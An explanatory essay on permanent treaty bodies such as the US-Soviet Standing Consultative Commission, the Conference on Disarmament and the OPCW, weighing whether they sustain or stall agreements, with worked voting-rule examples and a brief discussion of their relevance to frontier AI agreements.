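# Standing international bodies for arms control and AI agreements: do they entrench a regime or stall it?

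## What is a standing oversight body, and what is the dispute about it?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to oversee their first agreements on strategic weapons. Its members were still settling disputed points in August 1997, when Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) published the closing statement of their 55th session. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member forum in Geneva for writing disarmament treaties, has produced no treaty since 1996, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Any single member can block a decision in either body.

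Many arms control agreements create a permanent body because negotiators cannot foresee every weapon, accident or quarrel the agreement will have to cover. Supporters say these bodies keep agreements working, while critics say they let any reluctant government hold up the rest. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, since governments and researchers have begun to propose permanent bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

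### What counts as a standing body

A standing body is a permanent commission, council or committee that an agreement sets up to run, interpret or revise it after signature. An ordinary negotiation ends when the delegates sign a text or give up, and no one has continuing authority over the text.

A review conference is easy to confuse with a standing body because it recurs. The members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, meet about every five years to review the treaty and negotiate a final document, then disperse. Their 2026 conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The NPT has no permanent council of its own that could have resumed work on the draft the following month.

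A secretariat is a permanent body, but it does not make the decisions. In August 2026 a working group of states was trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against germ weapons. The convention's small Implementation Support Unit circulated a seventh revision of the group's draft report a few days after the group's session closed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The unit's staff handle the draft, but only the states can adopt it.

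The Conference on Disarmament fits the definition loosely, since it administers no treaty and exists to write new ones. It still belongs in the dispute because it is the easiest example for critics of permanent forums to cite.

### Three organs, or two delegations

Treaties with many members tend to set up three organs. The conference of the parties, the meeting of all member states, is at the top. An executive council, sometimes called a board, is a smaller group of elected or appointed states that makes decisions between full conferences. A technical secretariat employs the inspectors, analysts and administrators. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has these three organs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has them under other names.

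The division matters because different organs hold different powers. In the IAEA the full conference needs two thirds of the votes to amend the statute or suspend a member, while the board needs two thirds for the budget and for electing the Director General, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). (Forethought is a research group; its survey is a rough note by a self-declared non-expert who leaned heavily on conversations with language models, so it serves better as a map of the literature than as an authority.)

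A lighter version of the same design spread through environmental treaties. Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*, described how many such agreements since 1970 combined a conference of the parties, subsidiary bodies and a secretariat without founding a traditional international organisation. The members of these bodies often have power to develop the content of the agreement as well as to supervise it, so a state's obligations ten years after joining may differ from those it signed up to.

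Two-state treaties need far less structure. The American and Soviet governments each sent a commissioner, a deputy and any advisers they wanted to private sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission at least twice a year (CIA, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, 1976). The commission had no independent staff and took no votes. Later treaties between Washington and Moscow had similar commissions. Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019) points out that none of these treaties created an autonomous organisation to collect data, judge disputes and enforce the rules. Each government watched the other with its own satellites and drew its own conclusions. They compared these conclusions in the commission, which could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research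 organisation.

### What the members do there

Much of the work is interpreting treaty terms. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and its rules depended partly on whether a radar had been "tested in an ABM mode", a phrase open to argument. An agreed text from the commission, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces in part, narrowed the phrase's meaning. A radar did not meet the description merely because strategic missiles crossed its field of view during its ordinary operation. The parties were to bring any new ambiguities back to the commission.

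Members also exchange data, such as declarations of what they hold or have destroyed, and discuss suspected breaches. Podvig and Woolf found that most questions in the US-Russian commissions were fairly technical, and the two sides could resolve them by explaining an odd activity or adjusting a procedure. Governments also raised serious accusations in the commissions, though they could pursue these through embassies or between presidents as well.

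A standing body may also help revise the treaty. Many treaties carry a technical annex, a detailed list or schedule that members can often change by an easier procedure than the treaty itself requires. The lists of controlled chemicals in the chemical weapons ban are an example. Amending the main text is harder, and the body usually does only the preparatory work. Under the ABM Treaty, the commission considered proposed amendments, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security. A body with power over an annex can keep a treaty current on its own authority, while one that can only discuss amendments depends on governments, and often on their parliaments, to adopt them.

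### The case that permanence makes agreements last

A regime is entrenched when it has become hard to abandon or weaken, whether its rules are good or bad. Supporters of standing bodies say this happens in several ways. Permanent staff build up expertise that a new negotiation would have to rebuild. Delegates get used to meeting, even in years when their governments barely speak to each other. Each side gets information about the other that it would stop getting if it left. And a government with a complaint can pursue it through legal channels instead of withdrawing.

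Some of this was intended from the start. According to the CIA, American and Soviet negotiators raised the idea of continuing consultation in 1969, before they had a treaty, because they expected problems to arise after any agreement. In 1997 the US Department of State's *Fact Sheet on Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* still described the commission as a means to the treaty's "continuing viability and effectiveness".

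It can be hard to tell whether a commission helps an agreement last, because governments that already want it to last will both create a commission and behave well in it. Podvig and Woolf report that analysts still debate whether arms control produced the political changes of the late Cold War or resulted from them, and they conclude that the parties' commitment matters most. A long run of sessions is therefore weak evidence that the commission sustained the agreement. Better evidence comes from cases in which a government's enthusiasm faded but the body's procedures, information or staff still made it harder to leave or cheat.

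### The case that permanence gives delay a home

A body stalls when its procedures delay or prevent new rules, findings or enforcement, whether or not anyone intends this. The simplest way this happens is by objection in a body that works by consensus. Such a body takes a decision only if no member formally objects, so one government can block the rest, and in a permanent body it can do so again every year.

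A standing body can also stall progress without any member objecting, because a government under pressure to act can point to the body as proof that it is acting. If this argument is right, a weak standing body can be worse than none. *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov, 2005) studied this in forest policy, where talks on deforestation had repeatedly failed to produce an agreement. Rather than abandon the talks, governments created the United Nations Forum on Forests and deliberately gave it no power to decide anything. Dimitrov later argued on the Ecopolitics Podcast that an empty institution takes the pressure off governments by letting them claim that they have already established something and need nothing else.

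Defenders reply that critics are wrong to blame the institution. Tahir Hussain Andrabi, the Pakistani diplomat who took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026, told its members that the bus is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). His government has long opposed talks there on banning the production of fissile material for weapons, so he is not a disinterested defender. But history supports him, since the Conference and its predecessors drafted the NPT, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the 1996 nuclear test ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed these achievements in *Secretary-General Urges Conference on Disarmament to Move Humanity Closer to Peace* before calling the current situation "total deadlock". Andrabi's point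 was that the body did that work under essentially the same rules. The consensus rule alone therefore cannot explain why it produced treaties in some decades and none in others.

But it does not follow that the consensus rule is harmless. Almost any procedure works when members broadly agree, so the choice of procedure matters mainly when they disagree. In those cases, consensus gives the most reluctant member control.

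A recent decision shows how hard it is to separate the two claims. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, met in Geneva after more than ten years of discussion about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said that it put the problem off for two more years, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI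 killer robots but no firm* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, by the Red Cross's count, but the convention's members decide by consensus.

Both descriptions fit the same text. Choosing between them requires knowing whether, without the Geneva forum, those 163 states would have negotiated a treaty among themselves, perhaps without the leading military powers, or dropped the subject. People who think existing bodies have failed do not always want fewer of them. Kim and Bridgewater (2025), in *Environmental treaties are paralysed*, propose a new standing process to assess the state of environmental treaties and the bodies attached to them.

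### When durability is the fault and delay the remedy

Whether entrenchment is better than stalling depends on the rule being entrenched. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration began a programme to defend American territory against missiles, which was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. People who thought such a defence would save lives had reason to object to a procedure that helped the treaty survive.

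Delay can be useful in the same way. American officials complained in 1983 that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the treaty's rules on location, and Moscow did not agree to dismantle it until 1989. But the radar had little military value, by Podvig and Woolf's account. Because Washington kept talking and did not withdraw, the treaty was still in force when the violation ended. When new rules are being made, delay protects against haste. In the literature that Forethought surveys, unanimity is associated with slow decisions, but also with less risk that a majority exploits the minority and with better compliance afterwards, since states tend to carry out what they have agreed to.

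Whether delay helps or harms also depends on the default outcome, which is what applies if the body decides nothing. A government that likes the default can wait without having to persuade anyone. Sometimes the default is that the old rule continues. The NPT remained in force after the failed conference of 2026, although experts saw its legitimacy shrinking, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported. Where no rule exists yet, as with a dedicated treaty on autonomous weapons, the default is to have none. A mandate may also expire. When the Conference on Disarmament set up five working groups in 2022, its decision covered only that year's session, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), so continuing the work required a new consensus.

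### Why frontier AI is a candidate

An agreement on frontier AI would have an unusually strong need for someone to maintain it. "Frontier" refers to whichever systems are most capable at the time, so any fixed list of systems or threshold of computing power would start going out of date the day the agreement was signed. Arms control has had a mild form of this problem. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had procedures suited to the missiles of the 1980s, and Podvig and Woolf found that they were poorly suited to a dispute decades later over a new Russian cruise missile.

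Checking compliance with an AI agreement would also be difficult. A satellite can photograph a radar that faces the wrong way. It can also photograph a data centre, but the image won't show what the computers inside are training or what the resulting model can do. Members would have to rely more on declarations, inspections and tests, and agree on what ambiguous results meant, which is what standing commissions ordinarily do.

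The same features make stalling more harmful. Security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity, according to the research that Forethought summarises, and states that regard AI as a matter of national security may well insist on it. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the autonomous weapons talks. If the members of the chemical weapons treaty fail to update their lists one year, most of the chemicals they worry about will be the same the next year, but a year's deadlock over frontier AI could leave in force a rule for systems that developers have already replaced.

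## How does a standing body keep an agreement open after it is signed?

On 26 May 1972, American and Soviet leaders met in Moscow and signed their first agreements on strategic weapons, the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Interim Agreement also barred both countries from turning launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but both governments knew when they signed that they had not agreed on what made a missile heavy. The Americans wanted a numerical definition and the Soviets would not accept one. On the last day of the talks, the US delegation read out its own definition, which was not binding on either country.

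According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, a missile whose size worried Washington but broke no agreed rule. The Americans raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in early 1975. The commissioners discussed it, then left it to the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, who by 1979 had agreed on a dividing line based on a missile's launch weight and the weight it could carry.

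### Why negotiators leave gaps

If the Americans had insisted on a definition in 1972, there might have been no agreement. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who has built a database of treaties, explains such gaps using the economic idea of an incomplete contract. A complete contract would set out what each party must do in every possible future. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) gives several reasons why we don't see such contracts: the parties cannot think of every possibility, deciding what to do in each one takes effort, and describing them all clearly enough for an outsider to judge can take too much work. Of the 145 agreements in her sample, 66 per cent faced uncertainty about how the world would change. The share was about the same among security agreements, though there were only 25 of them.

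Governments can cope with this uncertainty by limiting how long an agreement lasts, wording it vaguely, or including a right to suspend or leave it. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a limited duration as insurance, because states that expect circumstances to change what they gain may otherwise refuse to commit themselves at all. Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, also describes clauses that let a state revise or renounce its commitments as a form of insurance. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that states are less likely to break agreements designed to accommodate uncertainty, since uncertainty is a major reason why they break agreements.

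A standing body is one of the less common ways to build in this flexibility. According to Koremenos's 2016 book, also called *The Continent of International Law*, the average agreement has a withdrawal clause and creates no intergovernmental body. Arms control relies unusually heavily on organisations. Some 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements in her sample formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

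Her main thesis is that states choose these provisions to fit the problem they face. If she is right, comparing treaties with and without commissions will be misleading, because governments would tend to create commissions for the hardest problems, and those treaties might break down more often even if the commissions helped.

The 1972 agreements were flexible in several ways. The Interim Agreement had a five-year limit. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice, and the two governments were to review it every five years. Under both agreements, the SCC was meant to handle issues that arose in the meantime.

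Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that too much precision could backfire. If the treaty had put numbers on what counted as testing a radar "in an ABM mode", for example, Soviet engineers could have designed around them. General wording gave the Americans more room to challenge activities that worried them. Graybeal also thought it was essential to define the limited weapons clearly, and he warned negotiators against leaving problems to the commission that they should have solved themselves.

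### What the commission could do

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty listed seven functions for the commission. The two governments were to use it to:

- consider questions about compliance, including situations that were merely ambiguous;
- provide information voluntarily to reassure each other;
- consider unintended interference with "national technical means", the treaty's term for satellites and other remote surveillance;
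- consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling missile-defence systems;
- consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider further limits on strategic arms.

The commissioners had to agree on the procedures for destroying weapons, but they only had to "consider" compliance and amendments.

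The governments formally created the commission with a memorandum of understanding on 21 December 1972, and the commissioners signed its regulations on 30 May 1973. The regulations fill about a page and have no voting rule. With two members, any vote would have been unanimous or tied. Both commissioners acted on instructions from their governments.

Either side could block a result, but it could not stop the other from raising an issue. Under the memorandum, the commission had to hold an extra session as soon as possible whenever either commissioner asked, and either could bring up any matter within the commission's competence, even without notice. The Americans asked for a special session in early 1975 to raise their first complaints about compliance, and according to Graybeal the Soviets agreed without serious difficulty.

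Under the regulations, neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal told the senators that this did not give the Soviet commissioner a veto over the US government, which could release anything if it judged that doing so was in the national interest. Washington published a paper on compliance in February 1978. The Soviets objected in March but did not formally raise the matter again.

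Minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) show how the commissioners settled one detail. After three sessions on rules for dismantling old missile launchers and submarines, they still had not agreed where each country could take its submarines apart. On the night of 18 June 1974, the Soviet deputy commissioner telephoned Graybeal, the US commissioner, to say that Moscow had sent new wording, and the two sides met half an hour later. The Soviets proposed that the work take place only at shipyards on named coasts, where the other side's satellites could watch it. Graybeal added the words "or destruction" and put on record that the Atlantic coast of the United States included the Gulf of Mexico. He and General Ustinov, the Soviet commissioner, initialled the texts early the next morning.

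Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed the procedures in Moscow two weeks later. The protocol that put the procedures into force allowed the commission to amend them "as it deems appropriate", so the commissioners could change these detailed rules without going back to the US Senate for a new treaty.

### Three complaints from the 1970s

Most of the commission's work was of this kind. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance complaints took up only a small fraction of its time. The Soviets insisted that each side raise roughly the same number of complaints. According to the State Department, the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six by July 1979.

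One American complaint was about missile silos. The Interim Agreement banned new ones, and in 1973 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites, which would break the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets replied that they were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos. American analysts gathered more intelligence while the two sides kept talking through 1975 and 1976. The analysts concluded that the Soviet explanation was true, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977.

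Another complaint concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. The ABM Treaty barred both countries from testing air-defence equipment against strategic missiles, since they could otherwise have built a missile defence and called it air defence. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking missiles as they descended into a test range. The Soviets might have been starting to upgrade the system, or they might have been using the radar to take measurements for the range. They denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict the use of radars for range safety or measurement. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

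The Soviets had a complaint of their own, about the shelters that the Americans put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. Until 1972 the largest shelters had covered 700 square feet. From 1973 the Americans used shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which protected the work from the weather but also hid it from Soviet satellites. The Soviets said that this was deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The Americans denied it, but in early 1977 decided to cut the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviets said that this was not enough. In May 1979 the Americans stopped using the shelters, and the two sides wrote a rule against such coverings into SALT II.

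The State Department had reason to present this record favourably, because the Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve SALT II. But the record also includes outcomes unfavourable to Washington, which turned out to be wrong about the silos and gave way on the shelters. In the radar and shelter cases, one side changed its conduct without admitting that it had broken any rule. Private talks made that easier. Graybeal told the senators that confidentiality let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart.

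Some senators were uneasy about this. Edmund Muskie said the president kept telling the public that the commission had resolved every question, while the specific charges went unanswered. John Glenn thought an administration that had worked so hard to promote a treaty would be reluctant to report major violations of it. Graybeal disagreed. He thought a government that believed in a treaty had every reason to raise problems early, since an unanswered suspicion would grow and undermine the treaty.

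### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission failed to resolve the most serious complaint either side brought to it. Under the ABM Treaty, new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a large radar deep inland could help run a nationwide missile defence. The radar the Americans found near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

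Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking satellites and spacecraft, which an agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed large radars to do. They also accused the Americans of breaking the rules with two new radars in Texas and Georgia. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called this countercharge weak, since both radars were on the edge of the United States, as the treaty required.

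The negotiators had written an exception that depended on a radar's purpose, but they had not given anyone the authority to decide what that purpose was. A satellite could show where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, but observers could only infer its purpose until the Soviets finished building it and switched it on. The commission had only two members, so the Soviet side could repeat its explanation indefinitely.

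American critics of the commission thought this proved it was useless. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. "The problem is violations." In 1985 his superior, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Hamm, in *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the United States should abrogate the ABM Treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence about its radars and weapons programmes. These critics thought the commission was harmful as well as useless, because it gave the Soviets somewhere to talk while they went on building.

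The former commissioners read the record differently. Graybeal and the arms control analyst Michael Krepon acknowledged that the commission had not satisfactorily resolved the dispute, and that problems like it had contributed to President Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. But in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988), they were looking for ways to make the commission work better. Buchheim and Graybeal had argued in 1979 that it needed private discussion and governments willing to use it. Neither condition held in the 1980s. A New York Post column about the radar appeared in July 1983, so the accusation was public almost from the start.

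Evidence suggests that Washington had stopped trying to reach settlements in the commission. In the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a former arms control official wrote that Weinberger ordered the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, to use the commission only to accuse the Soviets and forbade him to explore questionable practices with them. The writer fiercely opposed the administration's policy, but official instructions to American delegates from Reagan's second term are consistent with that account. The instructions, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, told delegates to declare that the radar put the treaty's viability in question and to "refrain from entering into negotiations" on the outstanding issues. The delegates were still to give the Soviets an opportunity to correct the violations.

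These instructions show that the commission did not get a fair test, but more willing American delegates might still have failed. Moscow changed its position only in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, noted that the Soviet government had begun to admit that the radar violated the treaty and was also admitting that the invasion of Afghanistan had been wrong. Since the admissions came together, they most likely resulted from a change of policy at the top.

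*SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, a sympathetic article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, conceded that the commission could succeed only when the leaders of both countries wanted a solution. Perle would have agreed. He and the commission's defenders differed mainly over whether such a body was worth keeping. The 1970s cases suggest that it was, since the commission cleared up false suspicions that might otherwise have damaged the agreements. But that success was a poor guide to how it would handle a deliberate breach.

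### The 1997 agreements and the end of the treaty

By the 1990s the ABM Treaty had two further gaps. It restricted defences against long-range missiles but allowed defences against shorter-range ones, without defining the exact boundary between them. Its negotiators had also not foreseen that one of the two parties, the Soviet Union, would cease to exist.

The question of where to draw the dividing line became urgent after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States wanted better protection against shorter-range missiles and needed to know which designs were legal. The Clinton administration took it to the SCC in late 1993. The commissioners could not settle it alone, and Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the main points at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. The commission finished the texts that August, and the foreign ministers signed them in New York on 26 September.

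The agreements allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second if the parties tested them only against target missiles with speeds of up to 5 kilometres per second and ranges of up to 3,500 kilometres. The parties accepted the same limits on test targets for faster interceptors and banned basing them in space. They could not agree on which of the faster systems were legal, so that part of the gap remained.

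Under a separate memorandum in 1997, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine would together take the Soviet Union's place in the ABM Treaty. International law gave little guidance on which states inherited a treaty, and practice varied. Four former Soviet states had taken over the START treaty on strategic weapons, while the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles passed to all the former Soviet states except the three Baltic ones, according to *The Demise of the ABM Treaty* (Ifft, 2019).

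American opponents of the treaty saw this as a way to entrench it just when they hoped to get rid of it. Many of them argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, and that approving the memorandum would revive it. The memorandum would also increase the number of governments that had to agree to any amendment. The new limits on testing would add restrictions on shorter-range defences to a treaty that was not meant to cover them. Supporters replied that the agreements confirmed that most of the defences the Pentagon was then planning were legal. Both sides had a point, because the agreements made the treaty easier to comply with while also making it harder to change.

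Edward Ifft, the last US commissioner, later heard the same reasoning from officials of the George W. Bush administration. Some claimed that only Russia should sit opposite the Americans in the commission, in part because a treaty with one other party would be easier to get rid of than one with four. The Ukrainians objected strongly, and their commissioner asked Ifft in a formal meeting how he viewed Ukraine's participation. Ifft, who had no clear instructions, avoided the legal question by calling his colleague a "valued participant", and all four states continued to attend as equals.

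The 1997 agreements never came into force. In May 1997 the Senate had required Clinton to submit any agreement on successor states for its approval, which takes a two-thirds majority. He did not have the votes and never submitted the agreement. A minority of a legislature that had no part in the commission's work could therefore stop an agreement the commission had spent almost four years negotiating. The 1972 treaty remained in force with its old ambiguities.

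The commission met for the last time in late 2001. The Bush administration wanted to be free to test new kinds of missile defence and to deploy limited protection against countries such as Iran and North Korea. The administration allowed two weeks for the session, which Ifft thought far too short for the issues involved. Around midnight on 12 December he learned by telephone that his government would announce its withdrawal the next morning. On 13 December he asked the Russian commissioner, Viktor Koltunov, to let him speak first, and told the other delegations what American diplomats had just announced in their capitals. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

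Ratifying the 1997 agreements would probably not have prevented the US withdrawal. Any party could leave on six months' notice without asking the commission or the other members. Having four parties on the other side instead of one would have made the treaty harder to amend, but to leave it, the United States would only have had to notify four governments. More parties might have made withdrawal politically harder. But the United States withdrew despite wide international support for the treaty, so formal membership for Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine probably would not have changed the decision.

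The commission could have amended the treaty if the parties had wanted it to. In 2019, Ifft judged that the changes needed to make America's actual missile defences legal would have been "substantive but not monumental". But Russia showed no flexibility in the commission, and the United States had signalled that it would ask for more later even if Russia met its current demands. Neither side would compromise, so the United States, which disliked the existing terms, withdrew. Ifft concluded that the commission's final work was probably a sideshow, although he thought the personal trust its members had built might have helped to keep the aftermath calm.

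The ABM Treaty's history gives some support to Koremenos's view that inflexible agreements are more likely to break, but also complicates that view. The treaty was very flexible on paper, with a permanent commission, regular reviews and an amendment procedure, but in practice each of these needed the consent of both sides. Withdrawal was the only kind of flexibility a government could use alone. The commissions under later US-Russian treaties also worked by mutual consent.

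### The Novichok listing

A treaty with many members is hard to keep up to date if every government must approve every technical change. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an easier procedure for updating its technical annexes, including the schedules, which list the chemicals that members must declare and let inspectors check. An ordinary amendment fails if any member votes against it, and if it passes, every state that voted for it must ratify it. A technical change to the schedules can pass despite a member's objection and needs no ratification.

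Under Article XV of the convention, any member may propose such a change. The head of the secretariat evaluates it within 60 days, and the executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends approval and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote. This is a form of tacit acceptance, since silence counts as agreement. The change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of the approval. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

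The members first used this procedure to add chemicals to the schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Assailants poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. This was already illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But the Novichoks were not on the schedules, so the detailed rules on declaration and inspection did not cover them.

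The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals in October 2018, and the executive council recommended approval on 14 January 2019. Russia, which denied any part in the Salisbury attack, had proposed a longer list. After that list failed to win the council's support in February, Russia objected to the three countries' proposal within the 90-day period, so the decision had to wait for the conference in November. Russia then revised its list, dropping a group of chemicals that other members disputed, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

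Russia's objection delayed the first proposal by about eight months; it would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019. Russia also used the time to get most of its own list adopted, which made the final schedules broader than the original proposal. In the SCC, an American or Soviet refusal had ended the matter until the refusing government changed its mind. Under the chemical weapons procedure, Russia could slow the change and bargain over it, but two thirds of the members present and voting could have adopted it over Russia's objection.

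## How do voting rules and vetoes decide what such a body can do?

Russia had good reason to bargain over the Novichok lists in 2019 because the other members could have outvoted it, a risk no commissioner in the SCC faced. A voting rule matters even in a body that hardly ever votes, because a reluctant member has to consider what will happen if it keeps refusing.

### The main voting rules

Unanimity requires every member to agree, usually in a vote. Consensus also gives every member a veto, but it is a little easier to reach because a government that mildly dislikes a proposal can stay silent instead of endorsing it.

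A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a qualified majority is some larger share, such as two thirds. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, often in proportion to the money they contribute. Under a double majority, a proposal has to pass two counts, such as a share of governments and a share of the population they represent. Some councils have permanent seats for particular states, and in the UN Security Council those seats come with a veto.

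The table gives one body for each rule, including the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons ban. The rules for ITER, an international fusion project, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union come from Forethought's list.

| Rule | Body | Who votes | On what | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
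| Unanimity | ITER Council | 7 members (the EU is one) | Budget, director, new members, amendments | All |
| Consensus | Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | All decisions, including the yearly work programme | No formal objection |
| Simple majority | IAEA Board of Governors | 35 states | Most matters, including breaches of safeguards | More than half of votes cast for or against |
| Qualified majority | OPCW Executive Council | 41 states | Matters of substance | Two thirds of all members |
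| Weighted votes | IMF | All members, by financial quota | Amendments, changes to quotas | 85% of votes |
| Double majority | Council of the EU | 27 governments | Most EU laws | 55% of governments, with 65% of the population |
| Permanent seats | UN Security Council | 15 states, 5 of them permanent | Sanctions, use of force | 9 votes, with no permanent member against |

Most bodies mix these rules. On some questions, ITER's members weight their votes by contribution, which gives the EU about 45 per cent of the vote, but they had to adopt the weights unanimously. EU governments can outvote each other on most laws but not on tax. According to Forethought, the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and amendments.

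Voting rules can also create a veto that the treaty text doesn't mention. In the IMF, any member with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block an amendment, and only the United States has that many. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, divides its council into groups of states with different interests. Some decisions need two thirds of the council and a majority within each group, so a few states can block a proposal that most of the council supports. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar rule that requires majorities of both developed and developing countries.

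In its early years, Intelsat, which ran the first international network of communications satellites, let European governments acting together delay an important decision for 60 days but not block it. Such a decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 per cent, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra share dropped to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without any European votes.

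No voting rule suits every purpose, since a higher voting threshold protects the minority but slows decisions. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major systems unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and fair to members, rather than to the behaviour of great powers.

### Five states and one limit

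A small example shows how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose five states are setting a cap on a weapon, where a lower number is stricter. Their preferred caps are 40, 55, 60, 70 and 95. Each state accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred cap as the default outcome is.

Suppose first that the default is a loose cap of 100. The state that prefers 95 rejects anything below 90, because that would be further from its preference than the default is. By the same reasoning, the state that prefers 70 will accept a cap as low as 40, the state that prefers 60 will accept one as low as 20, and the other two will go lower still. Under unanimity, the strictest cap that can pass is 90. If four votes of five are enough, the state that prefers 95 can be outvoted and the cap can go down to 40. With three votes of five it could go down to 20, although nobody would propose that,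 since no state wants a cap below 40.

Now suppose the cap is already a strict 40 and some members want to loosen it. The state that prefers 40 rejects any change. The state at 55 accepts anything up to 70, the state at 60 anything up to 80, and the other two anything up to at least 100. Requiring unanimity therefore allows no loosening, requiring four votes allows a cap of up to 70, and requiring three allows a cap of up to 80.

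| Votes needed | Strictest new cap, if the default is 100 | Loosest new cap, if the default is 40 | Caps that no one can change once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 90 | 40 | 40 to 95 |
| 4 of 5 | 40 | 70 | 55 to 70 |
| 3 of 5 | 20 | 80 | 60 only |

A cap of 65 illustrates the last column. Three states want it stricter and two want it looser, so neither side has the four votes needed to change it. Under a three-vote rule, the stricter side would win and the cap would fall to 60, the middle state's preference. Under unanimity, no cap between the strictest and loosest preferences can be changed.

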